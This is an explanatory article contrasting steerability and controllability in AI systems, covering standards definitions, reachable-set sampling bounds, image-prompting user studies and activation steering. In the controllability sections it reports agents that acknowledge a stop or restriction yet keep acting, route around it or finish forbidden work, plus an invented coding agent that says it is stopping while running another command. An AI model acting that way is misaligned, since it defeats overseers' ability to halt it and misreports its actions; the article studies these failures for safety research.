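# Steerability of AI systems and how it differs from controllability

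## What steerability and controllability mean

Steerability and controllability both describe how far people can direct what an AI system does. Steerability is how dependably people can change the system's behaviour in the way they want, for example when a user asks a chatbot for plainer language or a company retrains a model to refuse fewer medical questions. Controllability is whether people can count on being able to bring the system to a required outcome, above all a stop, whatever it is doing at the time. Writers on AI use both words loosely, and some use them interchangeably.

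### Models, agents and rewards

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. The prompt is the text someone gives it to answer or continue, and developers usually place standing instructions, called the system instruction, before the user's words. A model on its own only produces text, so to let it act, developers put it in a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, passes it the results of earlier steps, and gives it memory, a plan and tools such as a web browser or a command line. A language agent is a language model in a scaffold that stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as readable text. Coding agents, which edit files and run programs with little supervision, are a common kind.

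Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, a person or program gives the result a numerical score, called the reward, and the training procedure makes actions that earned more reward more likely. This produces a policy, which is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which an agent chooses its next action. An agent is reward-maximising if developers have trained its policy to collect as much reward as possible, or if a theorist assumes that it does. The two families overlap, because developers also apply reinforcement learning to language models and then put the result in a scaffold.

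### What people mean by steerability

Some people who test language models use "steerability" to mean how well a model's output fits a target. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model's ability to adapt its output to the guidance, preferences, norms or constraints that users and developers supply. The most basic form is following instructions. More advanced forms are playing a consistent role, matching one person's preferences, and following the values, rules and manner of speaking of a particular community. The benchmark is a fixed set of questions that tests the last of these, using pairs of opposing Reddit forums. The model sees a dozen questions with answers in the spirit of one forum, then has to pick the answer that forum would favour from several options. In the paper's illustration, a model initially picks option B, but it picks A after seeing examples from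 a Linux forum and C after seeing examples from a Windows forum.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, defines steerability more broadly, as "the effectiveness with which engineering interventions can change an AI system's behavior". The interventions may come during training, through the choice of data or a further round of training, or after release, through prompts, limits on tools, live monitoring and even attacks. The paper's abstract has a slightly different wording, about how reliably one can shift behaviour toward *intended* outcomes. The difference matters for a model whose answers change greatly with every small change of phrasing, which is very steerable by the first definition but hardly steerable by the second, because nobody could use those changes to get a particular result.

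Hoscilowicz also treats any measurement of steerability as relative to a protocol, meaning a stated set of interventions, test scenarios and scoring rules. This is probably right. The paper's own experiment measured how a model responds to a sentence at the end of a prompt, but the same model may be far easier or harder to steer by retraining.

Developers use the word "steerable" more loosely. In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its work as building "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems". This mission statement names an aim but doesn't set a threshold that a system would have to meet. It also doesn't specify whether Anthropic, a business that builds on its models, or the user does the steering.

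### What people mean by controllability

Controllability has a precise meaning in control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with regulating machines and processes through their inputs. A system's state is the set of values that, together with future inputs, determines what the system does next. A system is controllable if, for any starting state and any target state, some sequence of inputs takes it from one to the other in finite time. A car that can turn its wheels can reach every point in an empty car park, but a car with its wheels locked straight ahead is not controllable, because it can only reach points on one line.

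The definition is weaker than it seems. It requires that a suitable sequence of inputs exist, but the operator may not be able to find it. A system may also count as controllable even if it cannot stay in the state it has reached. Finally, the definition concerns the system's internal state rather than its output, and engineers can sometimes drive the output to the value they want while the internal state remains unknown. If the goal is to stop a machine, reaching a stopped state is of little use if the machine cannot stay in it, and so is a display that reads "stopped" while the machine is still running.

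Standards bodies use a much less demanding definition of controllability. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gathers the committee's definitions. It reproduces the definition from ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard on AI concepts and terminology, which describes controllability as a property "that allows a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning". This requires only that intervention be possible, and doesn't specify how far it must reach or how often it must work.

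ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification, describes in more detail how an intervention happens. Someone has to observe the system's state and change it, and may first have to take over control. The handover takes time and energy, and uncertainty can arise on either side while it lasts. The final draft of the same text, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023), defines a controller as an authorised human or other outside agent. The controller works through control points, the parts of the system's interface that accept control, which can be as simple as a switch. A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. The draft classes uncertain states as unsafe, so an operator who cannot tell what a system is doing has to treat it as a hazard.

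According to arc42, an online catalogue of software quality terms, ISO/IEC 25059 uses the related term "intervenability" to mean that an operator can step in soon enough to prevent harm. Car makers include timing in controllability itself. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) explains that the safety standard for road vehicles rates a hazard partly by the chance of avoiding harm "through the timely reactions of the driver", in four classes from C0 to C3. Controllability in this sense depends on the driver and the situation as much as on the car, so it is hard to apply to a car without a driver. Shinde and colleagues want to replace the driver's reaction with the vehicle's own fallback capability, and to add how well people outside the vehicle can anticipate what it will do.

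Writers on human-centred AI, who start from the needs of the people around a system, extend the word differently. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) includes people's capacity to direct, oversee, intervene in and override an AI system, and also covers regulators and audit trails. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) qualifies this by noting that people hand tasks to AI to do less of the work themselves, so control has to be available when they want it without requiring constant use. A design that makes them watch every step and routinely correct it defeats its purpose.

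The definition closest to current worries about AI agents comes from Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, which argues that AI safety needs controllability as an objective in its own right. They call a system controllable if it remains reliably "interruptible, overridable, redirectable, and constrainable by explicit control signals at runtime" (while it is working) and keeps its ordinary usefulness when nobody sends such a signal. The last condition excludes a system that refuses every task, which would be easy to restrain but useless. Li and colleagues concede that a clumsy control layer would block harmless work, and that it may be reasonable to intervene as little as possible when little is at stake.

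They split the idea into five requirements:

- *Authority*: the system has a settled ranking of control signals, and a safety constraint from higher up reliably beats the user's request or the agent's own plan.
- *Interruptibility*: a stop takes effect in time. A refusal in words does not suffice, because the agent must also not carry on by another line of reasoning, through another tool, or by delegating the work.
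- *Runtime enforceability*: control binds the running system, for instance by blocking a forbidden tool call, and does not rest only on what training encouraged.
- *Persistence*: a restriction holds across long tasks and many turns of conversation, and against hostile instructions that reach the agent from outside.
- *Auditability*: the system logs control signals and their effects in a form that people can inspect afterwards.

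Persistence fills a gap in the control-theory definition, which does not require a system to remain in a state it has reached. Auditability is a different kind of requirement from the others. If an agent stopped reliably every time but kept no record, its operators would have control but little evidence of it. Li and colleagues propose all five requirements as a design target and do not claim that anyone has built a system that meets them.

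### Working definitions

Some authors treat steerability and controllability as synonyms. Hoscilowicz reports that newer and larger models can be more "steerable" under certain interventions, and concludes in the same sentence that growing capability need not reduce "controllability". Li and colleagues survey research on "controllable text generation", which is about guiding a text towards a topic, style or sentiment. Chen and colleagues would call that steering. The overlap is harmless as long as nobody takes evidence for one property as evidence for the other. For example, a model's ability to adopt any tone on request doesn't show whether an operator can halt it in the middle of a bank transfer.

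From here on, *steerability* means how reliably and precisely a given person can shift a system's behaviour towards a chosen outcome with the inputs available to them. *Controllability* means whether someone can bring a system to every required outcome, including being stopped, from any state. A *steering input* is anything people use to redirect a system: a prompt, a system instruction, further training, a change to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) or a stop signal.

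Steerability in this sense is a matter of degree, and it depends on who is steering. "Reliably" refers to how often the attempt works. "Precisely" refers to how close the result comes to the one the person chose, and to how far the steering avoids side effects, meaning changes in behaviour the person did not ask for. If a request for shorter answers consistently shortens them but also makes them less accurate, the steering is reliable but imprecise.

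Controllability is closer to a yes or a no. Because its definition includes the words "every" and "any", a single state from which the stop fails is enough to refute the claim. A test can find such a state but can hardly show that there is none, since testers try only a sample of the situations that an agent may get into. The working definition is less demanding than control theory's in one respect, since it covers every *required* outcome rather than every possible one. Nobody needs a language model that can produce every conceivable text, and most people would rather keep some texts, such as workable instructions for a weapon, out of everyone's reach. Somebody therefore has to write down carefully which outcomes are required. For example, "the agent stops" is a weaker requirement than "the agent stops and does not start again until its operator restarts it".

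### A power switch and a coding agent

A machine in a recycling plant might sort waste with a neural network that nobody on site can alter. A switch reliably cuts power to its motors, but the staff cannot get the machine to sort by colour instead of material, or to let glass through for an afternoon, so they can barely steer it. If stopping is the only outcome the plant requires, the machine is still controllable. It also meets the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of controllability, because the switch lets someone outside the system intervene.

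The verdict depends on the system being safe when it is off. The same switch would work just as reliably on a drone in flight, but the drone would fall and could hit someone below. The drone has to land safely, which a power switch cannot make it do.

A coding agent may follow nearly every instruction, writing in the user's preferred programming language, keeping to the house style and changing its approach when the user objects. Then, halfway through a long job on a customer database, the user types "stop". The agent replies that it is stopping but runs the next command, perhaps because its plan still lists three steps. This agent would score very well on most measures of steerability, but it is not controllable, because there is at least one state from which the user cannot stop it. The reply makes matters worse because the visible output matches what the user wanted while the process behind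 it does not.

The example is invented, but Li and colleagues observed behaviour of this kind. They built 900 high-risk tasks, each pairing an objective with a control condition and a restricted behaviour, and tested them on agents running GPT-5.2 in the OpenClaw scaffold. In 63 per cent of the tasks, the agent continued along the restricted path despite the condition. Adding publicly available safety extensions lowered the rate only to 58 or 59 per cent. In many of the failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction in its output, then went on anyway, looked for another route, or finished useful parts of the forbidden job. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents treated control signals, which should have been binding, as conversational preferences.

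The 63 per cent figure combines several kinds of failure, including giving usable help with a harmful request and getting round a stated restriction, so it is not the rate at which agents ignore a stop command. The tasks were also developed from prompting strategies meant to defeat safeguards. Because the control condition is part of the written task, it is unclear how many cases resemble an operator interrupting a running job. The study does support the narrower point that an agent can say all the right things about a restriction while its actions serve the restricted goal.

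The sorting machine lacks inputs that would let its staff redirect it. The coding agent has plenty of inputs but needs one that works however the model responds. The scaffold could supply it, because the scaffold is ordinary code that can end the loop that keeps calling the model. Controllability is therefore a property of the whole system, model and scaffold together, and a system may stop on command even if its model doesn't follow instructions to stop. Even then, stopping may not leave the system in a safe state, since the operator may be left with a half-altered database.

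### Four questions to put to a claim

The claim "this model is highly steerable" is incomplete in roughly the same way as "this medicine is effective". To complete it, one has to specify who steers the model, with what input, towards which outcomes, and from which starting states.

Several people can often steer the same AI system, but with unequal powers. A developer can retrain the model, a business customer can write its system instruction, and a user can only write prompts. A stranger may also be able to steer an agent through a web page it reads. Hoscilowicz distinguishes authorised steering, by the system's builders and users, from unauthorised steering by attackers. A high steerability score may be good for builders and users but worrying if it also applies to attackers.

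The type of input matters because results for one type do not carry over to another. Chen and colleagues steer models both by placing examples in the prompt and by training on them, and they treat the two settings separately. Showing that a week of further training can remove a behavior does not show whether a user can remove it by asking.

A person might also want to change different outcomes, such as a system's tone, its political outlook, its choice of tool or whether it stops. Success in changing its tone is weak evidence that it can be made to stop. The system may also be unable to produce the desired outcome at all. A model that has never learned Welsh will not write good Welsh, however well it follows instructions, and more prompting is the wrong fix.

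People tend to leave out the system's starting state. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the model answers separate multiple-choice questions, and Hoscilowicz collects a single response to each of 76 written scenarios, so both measure steering from close to a fresh start. An agent forty steps into a task, with a long record of its own decisions in memory and files half changed, may respond differently to the same words. The starting state is especially important for controllability, because the definition covers any state the system may be in.

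A claim that answers all four questions will sound less impressive than "highly steerable", but someone could check it. An example is "When a user asks at the start of a conversation, in plain English, for answers in French, the model answers in French 98 times in 100."

### Why neither property is alignment

Alignment concerns whether the people responsible for a system would endorse the goals and preferences that show in its behaviour. A system with excellent aims could still reject all correction. A system that did whatever the last person told it would be very steerable, but it would be dangerous if the wrong person were using it.

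For Li and colleagues, alignment shapes what a system tends to do by default, while controllability concerns whether it still yields to explicit authority when that default is unsafe or disputed. They consider the objection that a failure to stop is simply a failure of alignment, because a better-aligned model would have learned to defer to oversight and would halt when told. They reply that the two properties have different targets, and that controllability matters most while alignment is imperfect or in doubt.

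The objection seems half right. If a stop command works only because the model was trained to obey it, one flaw in training can damage both properties, and a test of one is partly a test of the other. The objection fails where the stop comes from outside the model. Code that blocks a tool call or ends a process does not depend on the model's aims, so it works on a badly aligned model just as it does on a well-aligned one, at least until the model finds a way around it.

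## Whether a steering input exists and whether a person can find it

When someone can't get the picture they want from an image model, either no prompt would produce it or the person hasn't found one that would. The two failures look the same on the screen but need different remedies. *GENCTRL* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for estimating which outcomes a given kind of input can produce. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) measures how far people fall short of the best output a model could have given them.

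### A conversation as a control system

Cheng and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, treat a conversation with a model as a control system in the engineering sense. The state is the text or image the conversation has reached, starting from an opening prompt. The input is whatever the user does next. In their experiments this is a written request, but the mathematics would also cover a change to the model's activations. The dynamics are the model, which turns the conversation so far and the new input into the next output. A function called the readout then measures the one quantity in that output that the user cares about.

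In their illustration, the readout is the number of characters in the model's answer. A user asks for a string of five characters, and the model answers "A string", which has eight. When the user points this out, the model tries "Cake", which has four, and after another correction it answers "Cakes", which has five.

The *reachable set* from one opening prompt contains every measured value that some sequence of inputs can produce from there. For an opening prompt x₀, a collection of allowed inputs U and a turn t, it is

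R(x₀, U, t) = { y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ from U give the measured value y at turn t }

A system is *controllable* on a target set of values if, at some turn, the reachable set from every opening prompt equals the target set. This is narrower than the earlier working definition because it covers only the quantity someone chose to measure.

Requiring a value to be reachable from every opening prompt is strict, so Cheng and colleagues define a relaxed version, the *α-controllable set*, which contains each value reachable from at least a share 1 − α of opening prompts. Their example uses four openings (a blank start, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey"), and the inputs are requests for a sentence of some length from 1 to 10. Suppose that lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 can each be reached from exactly three of the four openings, and every other length from fewer. With α = 0.25, the α-controllable set is {2, 3,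 5, 8}.

The three successful openings can differ from one length to another. Suppose the blank start fails only for length 2, "Hi" only for 3, "Hello" only for 5 and "Hey" only for 8. All four lengths are still in the α-controllable set, but no opening can reach all four, and with α = 0 the set is empty. So most conversations can reach any given outcome in the set, but a particular conversation may not be able to reach all of them.

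A system may also be able to produce a value without producing it on request. If requests for length 3 always produced length 8, and requests for length 8 always produced length 3, both lengths would be reachable. Cheng and colleagues use *calibration* to mean that the output follows the request. They measure it with the average distance between request and result and with two correlations. One correlation measures whether the output rises whenever the request does, and the other measures whether it rises in a straight line.

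### What 104 samples can establish

Nobody can try every input, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the reachable set by sampling. They first divide the range of measured values into N bins. For example, a formality score between 0 and 1 with a tolerance of 0.1 gives ten bins. They then draw m inputs at random, run the conversation for each, and record which bins the results fall into.

How large m has to be follows from a short argument. If each draw has a chance of at least p of landing in a certain bin, the chance that m draws all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing one or more of them is at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting this no higher than a tolerated failure rate δ, and adding that N bins need at least N draws, gives

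m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

With N = 10, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.05, the second term is 103.3, so the researcher needs 104 samples. Those samples have at least a 95 per cent chance of including every bin that a single draw has at least a 5 per cent chance of hitting. The argument requires no assumptions about how the model works, so it holds even for a commercial model that outsiders can only query.

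The guarantee doesn't extend to rare outcomes. If a bin comes up in one draw out of a hundred, 104 samples will miss it about 35 per cent of the time, and covering bins that rare with the same confidence would take 528 samples. Which outcomes are rare also depends on how the researcher draws the inputs. If all of them are polite one-line requests, the result applies only to requests of that kind, and a strange or elaborate prompt might well produce something the sample never showed. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees don't carry over to other inputs, other readouts or other opening prompts. The estimate also doesn't provide a rule for choosing the right input, which they leave to future work.

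To test the bound, they had Gemma3-4B, a small language model from Google, write 10,000 responses to formality requests and used these as an approximation of the truth. They then ran the sampling procedure 200 times. It met the promised confidence with 104 samples, but about 40 would have been enough, so in this one setting the bound requires roughly two and a half times as many samples as necessary.

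Testing controllability means repeating the same exercise from many openings, and a second bound gives the number of openings. For α = 0.1, the experiments used 61 openings, and the formality test took 204 samples from each, or 12,444 conversations in all. The number of samples per opening rises from 104 to 204 because the confidence now has to hold for 61 reachable sets at once.

### Small models on simple tasks

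The main text experiments used three language models with three or four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets): SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. The openings were ordinary conversation starters unrelated to the task. The model then received a request, either alone or with five worked examples, and after each wrong answer it received an automatic reply stating what the user had asked for and what the model had produced. Few real users could give feedback this precise, such as telling a chatbot that its last sentence was 64 per cent formal.

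The table shows the fraction of the requested range that was in the estimated controllable set at the fifth turn. In these tests, the first request included examples and the model always chose its most likely next word.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
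| An even or an odd number | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Success on one task is evidently a poor predictor of success on another. Qwen3-4B covered the whole range of formality but only 7 per cent of the range of word lengths. On the word-length task, it tended to fall back on stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox. Without the five examples, none of the three models covered the full range of formality within five turns.

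Feedback often made the models overshoot. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B was asked for a text that was 25.65 per cent formal. Its first attempt scored 12.27, and after one correction it came within half a point of the target. In another, the target was 96.31 per cent and the first attempt scored 99.72. Over the next corrections, the model kept swapping a few words in the same stiff sentence about proceeding to a location, and the score stayed above 99.6.

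The zero for SmolLM3-3B in the last row is surprising, because the same model usually gave an even or odd number when asked for one. Cheng and colleagues take it as evidence that a model can follow requests almost perfectly and still not be controllable. That is true in principle, but the zero is probably due partly to their procedure, which keeps an outcome only if *all* 61 sampled openings reach it. If the model never produced a readable number from just one opening, the coverage would fall to zero. When α is 0.1, an outcome that 95 per cent of openings can reach belongs in the set by definition, yet it would pass this test only about 4 times in 100. According to a footnote in the paper, the estimate can only be too generous, but that holds only for outcomes that every opening can reach. A low coverage is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, though a coverage of 1.00 is strong evidence.

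When the researchers let the models choose words with some randomness, all three produced both even and odd numbers but matched the request less well, so mistakes can enlarge a reachable set. Image models showed a wider gap between the range of their outputs and how well those outputs matched requests. When asked for pictures with a given colour saturation, FLUX-s and SDXL produced the full range of saturations, but the correlation between request and result was below 0.1. The paper's main text describes saturation as not controllable, while its appendix calls these two models "theoretically controllable". The appendix is right by the paper's own definition, but a user would still find the saturation request useless.

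When prompts asked for between 0 and 20 objects of one kind on a white background, FLUX-s did best of four image models. The number of objects in its images had a correlation above 0.9 with the number requested, but was typically off by three or four. All four models did badly at placing an object in a named corner and tended to put it in the centre.

Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models covered more of the range on formality, string length and word length. Even so, the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average when given no examples, compared with 0.33 for picking a formality at random. These models are all small by 2026 standards, and the trend with size is a reason not to assume the table's results apply to the largest models.

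### Prompts that no one would think of

When Cheng and colleagues find that a value is unreachable, they show that requests of the kind they sampled rarely produce it, but a different kind of prompt might. Searching for an input can settle whether one exists in a way that sampling can't, because a successful search finds an input that works.

*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) used optimisation programs to search for a few tokens (words or pieces of words) that, when added to a prompt, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. The models tested were Llama-7b, Falcon-7b and Falcon-40b. Some tokens that a model had ranked among the least likely became the most likely when four or fewer tokens were added. So a low probability under ordinary prompts does not prove that an outcome is out of reach. However, the strings these programs find need not make sense, and a person may never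 think of typing them.

*Taming AI Bots* (2023) gives an earlier definition, under which a language model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, there is some opening that will almost certainly lead the model to produce it. In one respect this is easier to satisfy than the definition in *GENCTRL*, because the user can choose the opening and doesn't have to work from whichever one the conversation starts with. *Taming AI Bots* equates the search for the right opening with prompt engineering, and notes that whether a model is controllable becomes a much less trivial question if the search is limited to, for example, a prompt engineer's working day.

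Any claim that an input exists therefore depends on which inputs are allowed and how long the search may last. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on whether suitable edits to a model's parameters and activations exist, which widens the range of inputs well beyond text. As the range narrows towards what an ordinary person might type in a few minutes, the question of whether an input exists becomes the question of whether someone will find it.

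### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

Vafa and colleagues start from the user. Let r be a score for how much a particular user values an output, X the set of all conceivable outputs, and S the set that the model can produce. Write r*(X) and r*(S) for the highest scores available in each set, and r(h) for the score of the output that the user ends up with. Then

r*(X) − r(h) = [r*(X) − r*(S)] + [r*(S) − r(h)]

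The first bracket is the *producibility gap*, which no amount of skill with the model could close. The second is the *steerability gap*, the difference in value between the best output the model could have made and the one this user got. Suppose the best imaginable output is worth 10 to the user, the best the model can make is worth 9, and the user gets one worth 5. The producibility gap is then 1 and the steerability gap is 4. A more capable model could recover at most one point, and most of the loss comes from how the user and the model work together.

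A model with a small steerability gap can still serve users badly. An image model that draws the same grey square for every prompt has a steerability gap of zero, because the square is both the best output it can make and the output every user gets. If the square is worth 1 to our user, the producibility gap is 9. Under the definition in *GENCTRL*, this model is also perfectly controllable on a target set that contains only the grey square. Its defect shows up in coverage instead, because the model reaches only one of the bins the researcher cares about.

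Vafa and colleagues produced a mild form of this in practice. Image models typically start from random noise set by a number called the seed, so the same prompt gives different pictures with different seeds. The researchers restricted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to one, two or three seeds instead of the usual four billion or so. With fewer seeds, people got closer to the pictures they were aiming for, but the model could no longer come as close to pictures from other sources. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since DALL-E 3 is more sophisticated than DALL-E 2 but was no harder to steer. In *The Steerability of Generative Models*, an MIT thesis that grew out of the same work, Bentley (2025) describes the aim as making *everything* a model can produce easy for people to reach, which rules out improving the score by shrinking what the model can produce.

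### Can people reproduce a picture the model has already made?

Measuring the steerability gap requires knowing what the user wants and what the model can produce, and normally both are unclear. Vafa and colleagues solve this by generating an image with the model, showing it to a participant, and asking the participant to reproduce it with the same model. Because the model has already produced the image, the producibility gap is zero, and any remaining difference between the participant's image and the original counts as the steerability gap.

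The experiment covered ten text-to-image models, with 277 participants and 554 goal images. Each participant had five attempts per goal and saw each result before revising the prompt. Other people then rated 60 per cent of the attempts as unsatisfactory substitutes for the goal, including 27 per cent as very unsatisfactory, and were very satisfied with only 10 per cent.

Practice over the five attempts helped little. The raters judged the fifth image closer to the goal than the first in 62 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The figure ranged from 51 per cent for one Stable Diffusion model to 74 per cent for Photon-flash, which also had the highest similarity ratings.

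Comparing each person's best attempt with their first makes the results look better, with an average gain of 23 per cent on an automatic similarity score. But anyone who makes five different attempts will probably find that one of them beats the first. To measure this effect, Vafa and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 100 participants' first prompts without seeing the goal or any of the images. With as many rewrites as the participants had, the best versions achieved 52 per cent of the human improvement, so about half of what looked like learning to steer required no knowledge of the goal. With 20 rewrites, they achieved 87 per cent. The rewriting wasn't quite random, because the instruction asked for *more detailed* variations, and extra detail may help whatever the goal.

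Poor prompt writing doesn't account for all of this, because people often described what they wanted well enough and the model drew something else. The raters also judged whether each prompt better described the goal or the picture it had produced. It better described the goal in 54 per cent of first attempts and 62 per cent of last attempts.

### Where the two accounts come apart

Cheng and colleagues ask whether a suitable input exists, while Vafa and colleagues ask whether a person finds it. A value can be in the reachable set even if only one request in twenty produces it, and a user who wanted that value would probably give up before getting it. A person may also do well at everything they happen to try with a model whose reachable set is small.

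The steerability gap can reflect more than a failed search, because the set S contains everything the model can produce, some of which a user may have no way to request. In the image study, for example, each goal image came from a particular seed that the participants didn't know, so even the exact prompt behind it would usually have given them a somewhat different picture. In the invented example, suppose the model's best output is worth 9, the best that any wording could reliably produce is worth 7, and the user gets 5. Half of the steerability gap of 4 arises because no wording reliably produces the best output, and half because the user didn't find the best wording.

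Neither group measures that middle value. Vafa and colleagues repeated the study with participants free to choose the seed, on the eight models that allow it, and found no significant change. This doesn't settle how much of the gap is due to the seed, because a participant choosing among billions of seeds has almost no chance of picking the right one. The prompt-rating results suggest that better wording may be unable to close a considerable part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

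The distinction also affects which failures should worry an operator. If the operator must be able to stop the system, an input that stops it has to exist and the operator has to know it already, because an emergency leaves little time to search. If an outcome should be impossible, the failure of 277 ordinary people to produce it is little reassurance, because a program might produce it in an hour.

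### Headlines in place of pictures

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller study with 62 participants, 118 goal headlines and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants saw a news headline and a goal headline, which was the same headline rewritten in a distinctive style, and had five attempts to get the model to turn the first into the second. Raters were very satisfied with fewer than one result in five, and preferred the last attempt to the first in 47 per cent of cases, about what chance would give.

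This evidence is weaker than the image study's. Participants weren't allowed to use words from the goal headline unless those words were also in the original, since otherwise they could have told the model to repeat the goal headline. Outside the test, a person who wants a certain word in a headline can ask for it, which is one of the most useful ways to steer the model. The figures therefore probably overstate how hard it is to get the headline you want from these models.

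### Choosing instead of describing

If words are part of the problem, users might do better without them. Vafa and colleagues tested a method in which the participant writes one prompt and then only chooses between images. In each round, the model makes two variations of the current image by slightly changing the numbers from which it generates the image. The participant picks one of them or keeps the current image. Another version uses reinforcement learning to set the size of the changes, based on the round and whether the participant accepted the last suggestion. It was trained with a program in place of the human, which always picked the variation most similar to the goal.

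In a test with 500 participants and an older open model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, people got closer to a goal image by choosing among images than by rewriting text prompts. On ordinary pictures, the last image was closer to the goal than the first in 55 per cent of cases with text, 62 per cent with plain image choices and 74 per cent with a trained version of image choice. On abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe, the figures were 56, 67 and 71 per cent. In both sets, the average gain in similarity was more than twice as large with the trained version as with text. In the abstract of the published paper, Vafa and colleagues credit this doubling to simple image-based steering in general.

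"Double" refers to the improvement after the first picture. With text, that improvement was only 0.025 on the similarity score for ordinary pictures, so the trained method still added only 0.053. The same automatic score was used both to train the method and to measure the final results, which may slightly inflate the trained version's score. The model was the same throughout, but people improved their pictures more when they could point at what they wanted, which shows that the steerability gap depends on the means of steering as well as on the model.

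### Newer measurements

All fifteen models in the two benchmark studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the 60 per cent figure is not an estimate for the systems people use in late 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated the test directly on those systems. Researchers have since mostly tried to close the gap rather than measure it again.

In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), many users of an ordinary prompting interface still reported that repeatedly refining their prompts did not help. One kept adding to the prompt and found that "the generated image is not getting better at understanding" it. When the paper's system asked users structured questions, they rated the images as closer to what they had in mind.

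In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) train an assistant to ask clarifying questions. They define a question's value as how much its answer would improve the best result the assistant can expect to deliver. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, the assistant should ask about the table before the food. For training, they take a detailed description of an image, remove some of the details and turn the rest into a short request. A simulated user who knows the full description answers only what the assistant asks, and the reward is the share of the missing details that appear in the assistant's final prompt.

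In 456 sessions, 76 people then used the assistant to try to match a reference image. It brought them significantly closer to the reference than the same model did before this training, and it asked fewer questions and took less time. The study compares two assistants and doesn't separate what the image model could have produced from what the user obtained, so it can't show whether the steerability gap has narrowed since 2024. It does add to the evidence that some of the gap comes from missing information, which a system can ask for.

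For text, *DimSteer* (2026) replaces rewording with sliders. A program finds the sliders in the model's activations and labels them. The 16 participants generally found the labels descriptive and the effect of moving a slider predictable, which makes a good input easier to find. They were less confident that a slider changed only the attribute on its label. Thirteen of them used a view that compared the text before and after, and nine kept it open the whole time they used the sliders.

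## How precisely language models respond to steering

Even when a request changes the text in the intended direction, the user still has to check how much it changed and what else changed with it. A request for a more formal letter may produce one that is barely more formal, or one that is formal enough but twice as long. How often these problems occur depends partly on whether the steering is applied through the prompt, the model's parameters or its internal activations.

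### Three channels

Instructions in a prompt reach the model as tokens and don't change its parameters. As the model computes each new token, it draws on earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. According to *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), this is how an instruction's influence spreads through the layers of the network and on to later words. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that prompts change the internal states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. An instruction lasts only while it is in the text the model is reading, so it doesn't carry over to a new conversation. Prompting is usually weakest at controlling how much a behaviour changes. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, point out that it has no explicit mechanism for adjusting the strength of a behaviour continuously. A user can write "slightly"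 or "much", but those words don't specify an exact amount of change.

Further training changes the model's parameters. Developers supply either example answers for the model to imitate or a reward for good ones. The new behaviour needs no reminder in the prompt, and everyone who uses that copy of the model gets it until somebody retrains the model or goes back to an older copy. Training takes data and computing time, and with too little data it can achieve less than the same examples would in a prompt. Because the model uses the same parameters for every task, training for one can also affect others. For example, training a model to reason better can make it worse at following instructions.

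Activation steering acts on the numbers in between. For each token, every layer of the model turns one long list of numbers, the hidden state, into another. A program can add a second list, the steering vector, at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the ordinary hidden state, v is the steering vector and α is a strength that the operator sets. The simplest way to compute v, called DiffMean, is to take the average hidden state over texts that have the desired quality and subtract the average over texts that lack it. Steering this way doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model returns to normal as soon as the program stops adding the vector. It also works on other neural networks, including an agent that solves mazes, but it requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

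When a steering vector fails, the usual cause is a badly chosen strength. For example, if the goal is to explain machine learning using emojis, a vector that is too weak produces an ordinary explanation, and one that is too strong produces only a row of emojis.

### Splitting an error in two

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure how far and in which direction a model's rewrite of a text misses the user's request. They treat each text as a point in a space whose axes are attributes such as reading difficulty and formality, each scaled from 0 to 1. The source text is the point z₀, the text the user wants is z*, and the model's output is ẑ. The *steering error* is the straight-line distance between ẑ and z*.

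Suppose the axes are reading difficulty and formality, in that order. The source is at (0.2, 0.5), and the user asks for a harder text that is just as formal, at (0.6, 0.5). The model returns a text at (0.5, 0.7). Difficulty rose by 0.3, which is 0.1 less than the user wanted, and formality rose by 0.2 when the user wanted no change. The total error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22.

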